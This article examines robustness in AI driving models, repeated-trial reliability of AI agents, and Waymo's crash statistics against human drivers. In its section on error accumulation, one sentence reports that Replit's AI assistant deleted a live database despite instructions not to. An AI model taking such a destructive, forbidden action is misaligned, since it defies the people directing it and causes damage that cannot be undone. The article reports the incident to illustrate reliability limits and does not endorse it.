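On degraded images, the larger ReCogDrive model lost half as much as the smaller one, and the two scored almost the same on clean images. The models also differed in their earlier training, so size may not be the only cause. Training on degraded images had a similar effect. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model on blurred and darkened images, its loss on such images fell from 2.20 points to 0.38, and its score on clean images did not drop. The benefit extended to motion blur but hardly at all to compression or noise. Their own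 model, DriveBase+, combines the larger size with this kind of training.

A small drop in score under shifted conditions does not by itself show that a model is robust. NoRD's score fell less than that of the larger ReCogDrive model, but it was by far the lowest, and Fu and colleagues found signs that NoRD was partly ignoring its camera. Blurring the images does little harm to a model that hardly uses them. Scores in ordinary conditions were also a poor guide to how models ranked under shift. In simulated snow, 17 of 55 pairs of models changed order.

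Two other studies support the claim that better models do better in bad weather. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a relative measure of collisions stayed between 100% and 200% for planners built on language models, but reached 908% for others in extreme weather. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports that its planner had a collision rate of about 0.17% in simulated snow, rain and fog, roughly half that of SparseDrive, an earlier system. That was still about twice the planner's 0.08% rate without bad weather.

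These studies altered the images digitally, and *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) cautions that robustness to artificial changes doesn't necessarily mean robustness to natural ones. Tests on the road are harder to repeat. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes tests of a real vehicle with mud on the windscreen, raindrops and glare, but only three runs in each condition. A system that fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three.

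### Unfamiliar objects

For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The routes in each pair have the same streets and traffic, but one contains something missing from the usual training scenarios, such as an animal crossing the road where a pedestrian normally would, or hay bales across both lanes. A model succeeds if it finishes the route without a collision or traffic violation.

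| Model | Success on ordinary routes | Success on altered routes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 |

Something like accuracy on the line holds here. Models that drive better in ordinary conditions also tend to drive better on altered routes, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two success rates. But a straight line fitted to the seven models has a slope of only 0.64, so a model with ten points more ordinary success tends to have only about six points more on altered routes, and the gap between the two rates widens as ordinary success rises. TransFuser++, which uses lidar as well as cameras, is about three points above the line, and SimLingo,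 which is built on a vision-language model, is about three points below it. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just seven models and they differ in much more than size.

The worst results came when Gerstenecker and colleagues put a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero, even though TransFuser++ has lidar and PlanT 2.0 receives the positions of objects directly from the simulator. When the models just had to slow down for something unfamiliar, a combined score fell by only 7.2% on average.

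Newer systems have improved quickly. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model BridgeDrive succeeds on 85% of routes, averaged over the ordinary and altered halves. Even if it succeeded on every ordinary route, its success rate on the altered ones must be at least 70%, higher than that of any model in the table. This supports the capability view. But *ROSE-Drive* also improved existing models without retraining them, by adding software that tracks unfinished manoeuvres, takes over some of the driving and checks commands. This software raised SimLingo's average success rate from 67% to 80% even before it was tuned on *Fail2Drive*. Better training can help too. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained a model on situations that arose from its own driving, and the model's success rate on the altered routes was about eight percentage points higher than SimLingo's.

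*CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, compares model sizes more cleanly than *Fail2Drive*, whose models differ in design. The researchers inserted 50 kinds of obstacle into 29 driving scenes and asked models to choose an action, such as slowing down and staying in the lane. They also tested the models on ordinary driving with a different set of questions, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

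| Model | Ordinary driving | Unusual objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 12.4% | 50.3% |
| The same model after training on driving | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 29.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 32.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.0% |

Larger models generally chose better actions around unusual objects, although the trend reversed between 8 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did best by a wide margin, but it still chose an unacceptable action in about a fifth of the scenes where an obstacle blocked the whole road. Newer models may do better. Training the smallest model on ordinary driving greatly improved its score there but made it worse around unusual objects. Adapting a model to drive can therefore erase the general knowledge that the capability view relies on, unless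 developers take steps to preserve it.

Choosing an action is also easier than carrying it out. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, digitally placed a pedestrian or stationary car in the path of a moving car, between half a second and two seconds ahead. They compared each model's plan with the one it made for the unaltered scene, so any difference was a reaction to the object. Seeing a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead raised the share of safe plans by only 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points in the four models trained on NAVSIM. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 improved by 36 points on scenes like those in its training data, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Its written reasoning usually included an instruction to slow down or stop, but its planned trajectory did not slow the car enough.

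Contrary to the accuracy-on-the-line pattern, some of the training that raised ordinary scores weakened these reactions. ReCogDrive was trained in three stages, and its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. Over the same stages, the benefit from seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead, at speeds below 20 km/h, fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The first two versions also used different components to produce the trajectory.

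Theodoridis and colleagues then retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the trajectory, using about 23,500 edited scenes mixed with ordinary ones. The average benefit from seeing an object in the way rose from 0.5 points to 41.4, while the NAVSIM score fell by only 0.2. The benefit was 28.1 points for animals, which were absent from the edited scenes, so about two-thirds of the improvement carried over to a new kind of object. This is good evidence against Koopman's doubt that fixes generalise far. The model improved without becoming larger, which suggests that it mainly lacked examples of hard braking.

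Each of these tests scored a single plan, but a real car might brake a moment later. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) checked this in closed-loop simulation, where the driving model could replan repeatedly as it approached an obstacle. Adding a stationary vehicle to 24 reconstructed scenes raised the rate of front collisions from about one in four to about four in five.

### New cities

Experiments in new cities show large drops in performance but reveal little about the effect of model size. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive only on recordings from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The model's average position error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Letting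 the model adapt during the test reduced the collision rate in every district, but in One-North it fell only from 0.45% to 0.25%.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) similarly found that models moved from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh performed much better after adaptation, which used no recordings of local drivers. This suggests that a company entering a new city should expect to adapt its software, whatever the model's size. *CityGen* (2026) notes that systematic ways to evaluate driving models across cities are still limited. None of these studies compares a small and a large version of the same model.

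A higher success rate in a new place may not mean safer driving either. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested three methods in four unfamiliar simulated towns. The most successful method completed 14.3% of its drives. The least successful completed only 5.8%, but its collisions happened at an average of 4.9 km/h, less than half the speed of the other methods' collisions.

### Why the average can fall without the worst errors

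In the Singapore test, SparseDrive's average position error was almost the same in One-North (1.06 metres) and Queenstown (1.08 metres), yet its collision rate was 4.5 times higher in One-North. Collisions depend on a few large errors in the wrong place, which have little effect on an average that mostly reflects small, common errors.

Suppose a fraction q of situations are rare and dangerous. Then

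average error rate = (1 − q) × e_common + q × e_rare

If q, the share of situations that are rare, is one in 10,000, a model that fails in 1% of common situations and 50% of rare ones has an average error rate of 1.005%. A larger model that halves the common errors and leaves the rare ones unchanged has an average of 0.505%. On a graph, this looks the same as halving both kinds of error. If the common errors are brief hesitations and the rare ones are collisions, the larger model drives more smoothly but is no safer, because it collides just as often.

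Common and rare errors may also both fall with scale, but at different rates. If common errors are proportional to C^(−0.3) and rare ones to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, then a thousand times more computation cuts common errors by about 87% but rare ones by only 29%. These exponents are invented, but Baniodeh and colleagues found that prediction errors for Waymo's own car, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists fell at different rates.

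Progress on the most serious errors will probably be slower. At average American rates, 5.6 million miles of driving would include about 11 reported crashes and 0.06 deaths, so even Waymo's large dataset probably contained very few examples of the worst situations. The training loss also measures how well a model predicts movement, without giving extra weight to mistakes that could kill someone. Because training is underspecified, two models with the same average loss can behave differently in situations that the data hardly cover.

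Progress needn't be slower, because a larger model may acquire an ability that removes a whole class of rare errors at once, as GPT-5.5's lead on unusual objects suggests. A smooth average curve can't show whether this is happening. Waymo could find out by plotting a separate curve for each severity of collision in its simulator, using importance sampling to produce enough of the most serious collisions.

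## Repeated trials of AI agents

Researchers can give an AI agent the same task as many times as they like to see whether a failure was random, whereas engineers can't repeat a scene from the road exactly. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% of them all ten times. It had the ability to do the remaining tasks it solved, about 42% of the total, but didn't apply it every time.

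Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran a broader study, testing 15 models released over about 24 months. The models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. This is some of the best evidence that capability can improve without a similar gain in reliability, although several of the group's results favour the view that the two will improve together.

### Four dimensions of reliability

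Rabanser and colleagues compared how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into 12 metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | What it measures | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
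| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 minus (chance of a violation × average severity) |

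They use "reliability" to cover all these properties. Consistency is closest to reliability in the narrower sense of doing the same thing every time under ordinary conditions. Its full score also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check.

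The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

### How the consistency score works

Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 60%. The first succeeds 60% of the time on every task, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. The second always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. Its success rate on each task is either 1 or 0, so its outcome consistency is 1.

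With only five runs per task, as in the Princeton study, chance raises the lowest scores. The first agent would score about 0.23 on average, and even an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score about 0.2.

An agent that fails a task every time also gets full marks on it, so a high score can reflect a lack of ability. An agent with accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², however erratic it is. This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy but 0.64 at either 10% or 90%, so agents of middling ability can get the lowest scores.

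### The tests

The study used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks made agents look better calibrated, since an agent that is right but marked wrong appears overconfident.

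Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. Results still varied, partly because a busy data centre can group the same calculations differently each time, which causes tiny rounding differences. Agents may be less consistent in practice, because developers sometimes need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy.

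To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and sentence fragments. They also renamed data fields, changed date formats, and injected faults such as timeouts into the agents' calls to outside tools with a probability of 0.2. Only about 2% of calls ended in failure (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), because the test software retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries.

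After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of each run for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

### Uneven progress

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give these results for one early model and two later ones:

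| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tasks without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled and violations became much rarer, but outcome consistency hardly rose. The remaining violations were only slightly milder, with an average severity of 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.6 for GPT-5.5 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models.

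On GAIA, overall reliability barely improved over time. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a full consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier. On the open web, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search, and its later steps build on that misreading.

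Most agents coped well with technical faults and changed data formats. Some were much more sensitive to paraphrased instructions, especially on GAIA. Agents also tended to choose similar actions across runs but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The scoring formula may also contribute. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. An agent with 12.9% accuracy can't score below 0.55, because it fails most tasks every time, whereas GPT-5.5, with 62.8%, could in theory score as low as 0.07. The small models' scores are therefore weaker evidence against the capability view than they appear.

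### Results that favour the capability view

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size. Models that reason at length before answering were also more reliable on the whole than those that don't. On GAIA, the four most accurate agents were also the four most reliable, and accuracy and overall reliability had a correlation of 0.76 across all 15 agents.

Accuracy and overall reliability are strongly related, but an agent with ten more points of accuracy tends to have only about 0.02 more overall reliability. Driving models showed a similar pattern. Those that were better at ordinary driving also did better on routes with unfamiliar objects, but the improvement was smaller.

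Higher accuracy may also have directly caused some of the gains in reliability. An agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated by succeeding more often, without getting better at judging its own work. Discrimination, a stricter test of that skill, didn't noticeably improve on GAIA.

### Does enough capability make an agent reliable?

An agent that succeeded at every task would be perfectly consistent, and it would be right to report complete confidence. One could therefore object that reliability needs no separate attention, because making agents more capable will also make them reliable.

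Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfectly accurate agents but call it "practically vacuous" for less accurate ones. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep devising harder tasks. Until accuracy is nearly perfect, two equally accurate agents can differ as widely as the pair with 60% accuracy.

This difference disappears as accuracy rises, because the minimum possible consistency score rises too. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so a user can infer almost nothing about consistency from accuracy. At 99% accuracy, outcome consistency must be at least 0.96.

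That still leaves one failure in a hundred, which may be too many. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent working alone where the stakes are high needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach this, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, though they admit that extending the current trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years.

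### Testing the reply on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 newer models on questions where accuracy is already close to perfect. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in each family test the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, giving 16 correct answers in a row.

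The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure.

| Model | Correct on one try | Four tries at one question give mixed results | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 2.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 13.1% | 41.6% |
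| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

Much of the drop occurs because any imperfect model is less likely to be right 16 times than once. If failures were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their failures were concentrated on a few questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra almost always gave the same result when asked the same question again. Its remaining failures were mostly cases where it failed one version of a question every time but solved the others in the family. This is a lack of robustness, or of some narrow ability, more than a lack of consistency. Different models often failed on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, although the other three questions in the family caused few errors.

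These results support the objection more than Rabanser and colleagues' reply suggests. Inconsistency between runs nearly disappeared in the most accurate model. Ranking the 18 models by accuracy on one try also gives the same order as ranking them by the stricter measure, except that two neighbouring pairs change places. So for short questions, accuracy predicts consistency very well.

The reply is right, however, that 98% accuracy is not close enough to perfect. Even GPT-6.2 Astra would get at least one of the 16 answers wrong in about one family in 13. To get all 16 right in 99% of families, a model would need an accuracy of 99.94% if its failures were independent, or 99.75% if it always failed the same questions, each in a different family. Both figures are close to the lower end of the range proposed in *New Paper*.

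Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate of how models perform on everyday questions. Human testers answered 91% of the original questions in the final families correctly, but nobody measured how consistent they were over repeated attempts.

The objection is weaker for longer tasks, in which an agent has to search, use tools and make a series of decisions. Accuracy predicts consistency much less well on these tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.60, while an agent only six points more accurate scored 0.84.

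### How errors build up over a long task

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability s, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability

sⁿ

If errors at each step are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing ten steps correctly but only a 37% chance of completing 100. For a 95% chance of completing 100 steps, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time. An error rate that hardly matters in a chatbot can therefore make an agent useless for long tasks. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier research in which success rates fell sharply as tasks grew longer.

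The formula is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it catches and repairs a share d of them, its failure rate per step falls to

(1 − s)(1 − d)

If an agent gets 99% of steps right at the first attempt (s) and catches 90% of its mistakes (d), it fails at one step in 1,000. Its chance of finishing 100 steps is then 90%, compared with 37% without checking. If it catches only half of its mistakes, the chance is 61%. Checking can also introduce errors. If the agent that catches 90% of its mistakes also spoils one in every 200 steps it had got right, its chance of finishing drops to 55%.

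Self-correction works best when there is a clear test of success. A coding agent can run a program's tests and try again if they fail, but an airline agent that miscalculates a refund may get no sign of the error. With a perfect test and ten attempts without penalty for failure, the computer-use agent built on GPT-5 would complete 78% of its tasks.

The mistake also has to be reversible. Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an agent that notices such a mistake may be unable to undo it.

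Finally, the check must not repeat the original error. Kelly and colleagues found that giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its strict score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. If a model has miscounted the mugs, more reasoning based on the wrong number helps little. Repeated attempts wouldn't help much with GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures either, because it usually repeats the same mistake.

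An agent's confidence is an uncertain guide to what it should recheck. The most accurate agent on GAIA had a discrimination score of 0.57, little better than guessing. If it used its confidence to decide what to recheck, it would often redo correct work and leave its mistakes alone.

### How much applies to cars

Developers can use the same methods to test driving software, by running one simulated scene many times, changing details that shouldn't affect the right decision, and scoring the severity of failures separately from their frequency. Predictability also matters for a robotaxi, because its software has to detect when to slow down, stop or request help from a remote assistant. Software that can't distinguish difficult scenes from easy ones will request help at the wrong times, even if its average confidence matches its average accuracy.

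The consistency score is less suitable for cars, because a car that hit the same wall on every run would score 1. Such predictable failures are easier to avoid only if the operator knows where they will occur.

The study's numbers don't apply to cars either. Even if an agent succeeded in all 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks), this would only show that its failure rate was probably below about 2.3%. On GAIA, 825 perfect runs would lower that limit to 0.4%. Cars have to fail far less often than this, so the study can't show whether the gap between capability and reliability persists at failure rates that low.

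Errors also build up differently in driving systems and agents. A driving system makes a new plan several times a second from current sensor data, so it can correct a small steering error almost at once, while an agent may carry a wrong answer from an early step through the rest of its work. But an agent can often pause or start again, whereas a car in traffic has to keep acting and can't retry after a collision. Nobody approves each turn a robotaxi makes, but many agents have a person who reviews their work before it takes effect, which is why an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can still be a useful assistant.

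Reliability is easier to assess for driverless cars than for AI agents. Engineers traditionally define it as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure, no known distribution of tasks and no fixed set of operating conditions. A driverless car is designed for specified conditions, called its operational design domain. Collisions are usually easy to recognise and distance driven is a natural measure of exposure, so researchers can calculate a crash rate per mile and compare it with that of human drivers.

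## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo publishes a comparison of this kind every few months. Its latest figures, from 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody. The percentages and differences on Waymo's Safety Impact data hub imply these counts:

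| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The expected counts come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles.

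Crash rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights the human data by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If a robotaxi fleet drives three-quarters of its miles in the centre, the human benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or five per million miles.

The two sets of data must also count the same thing. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company's record includes every crash involving one of its cars, so Waymo counts crashed vehicles in the human data too. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by miles would make a fleet that matched human drivers look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

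Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, both for its own cars and for human drivers. It gets its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company running automated vehicles. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was legally parked, because police records would not list it as a crashed vehicle in either case.

The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by 47% (1/0.68). Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it undermines Waymo's statement that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, because the uncorrected difference is only 513 crashes. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments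 and serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

Waymo can't adjust its human benchmark for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crashes are more common late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then, the benchmark underestimates how often people would have crashed in their place.

### How much rests on three crashes

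The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three observed crashes, compared with 58 expected. If such crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual 95% interval for the long-run average runs from 0.62, where three or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance, to 8.77, where three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. These limits are about 1% and 15% of the expected crashes, which gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

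Three more serious crashes would have lowered the estimated reduction from 95% to 90%. But it would have fallen to 50% only if Waymo's cars had been in 29 serious crashes in total, so there is little doubt that they have far fewer than the benchmark. The count may be slightly too low, because Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

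Results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none.

### Deaths

By the time Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona, but were not directly responsible for either. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, showing that one fatal crash per 64 million miles is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million.

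This comparison is unfair to Waymo. It counts every fatal crash that a Waymo car was in, whoever caused it, while the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provides a better benchmark. Its data for Waymo's cities show 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving off the freeways, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two, but the difference is far too small to show that they are safer.

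The record to June 2026 is a little more informative. Waymo's count of three serious crashes over 271 million miles includes any fatal ones, so at most three were fatal. At the IIHS rate for human drivers, about six fatal crashes would be expected over that distance, but a fleet that matched human drivers would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The evidence therefore leans in Waymo's favour but is not conclusive. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that the company has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in a little over eight years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

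Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes people make, but it provides little evidence about deaths that only software would cause, because every crash in the sample began with a human driver.

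### Which crashes remain

Researchers at Waymo first compared its driverless cars with human drivers in a peer-reviewed paper in 2024, after 7.1 million miles. They found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a second peer-reviewed study, covering 56.7 million miles, which sorted crashes into 11 types. They found that crashes at intersections and crashes involving a single vehicle had fallen especially sharply. The data hub uses the same method, and its latest figures for injury crashes show the same pattern:

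| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Another driver probably hit the Waymo car in most of them, since this happened in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study. Better software can prevent only some such crashes, for example by braking less abruptly.

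Insurance claims give some evidence of fault, because people usually claim against the driver they hold responsible. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers in the same zip codes. Over 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% lower for Waymo, and there were no bodily injury claims. Over about 25 million miles, property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Both reductions are larger than the 82% reduction in injury crashes regardless of fault, which is consistent with other drivers causing most of the remaining crashes.

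Swiss Re also tested whether the reductions came from Waymo's cars being newer than most, with better brakes and safety features. Compared with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so vehicle age explains very little of them.

### A comparison from outside the company

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did not use Waymo's benchmark in the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports about Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they excluded incidents off public roads, incidents with the automation switched off, and events that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person in an ordinary car would have reported each crash to the police.

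They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel. Over 50 million miles, those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The method is subjective, but it requires no assumption about how many crashes people fail to report.

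The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also have affected the IIHS result. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark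 and would be 47% below the IIHS one. The IIHS comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo because it compares nearly all of the company's injury crashes with only the human ones that police recorded.

### Objections to the record

Waymo employees designed most of these comparisons. In January 2026, Mcity's director, Henry Liu, told Zipper that he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" of the safety of autonomous vehicles and that he lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data for anyone to download. The IIHS study, which appeared six months later, addresses much of this objection. However, its mileage and crash descriptions still come from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

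Another common criticism is that the cars operate only on mapped city streets, as Quartz (2026) reports. Liu adds that most of these streets have speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark largely answers this criticism for the five cities, because it compares the cars with people driving in the same places. But the results can't be extended to other roads, such as freeways, which neither comparison covers. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

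Waymo has also opened to the public in Houston, Dallas and Nashville, but its published comparison includes only cities where it has driven enough miles to give statistically meaningful results. The comparison therefore always leaves out the newest cities, where unfamiliar conditions are most likely to cause trouble. The results from Atlanta, the latest addition, are encouraging. Waymo's cars had 87% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark, a slightly larger reduction than in the five cities together.

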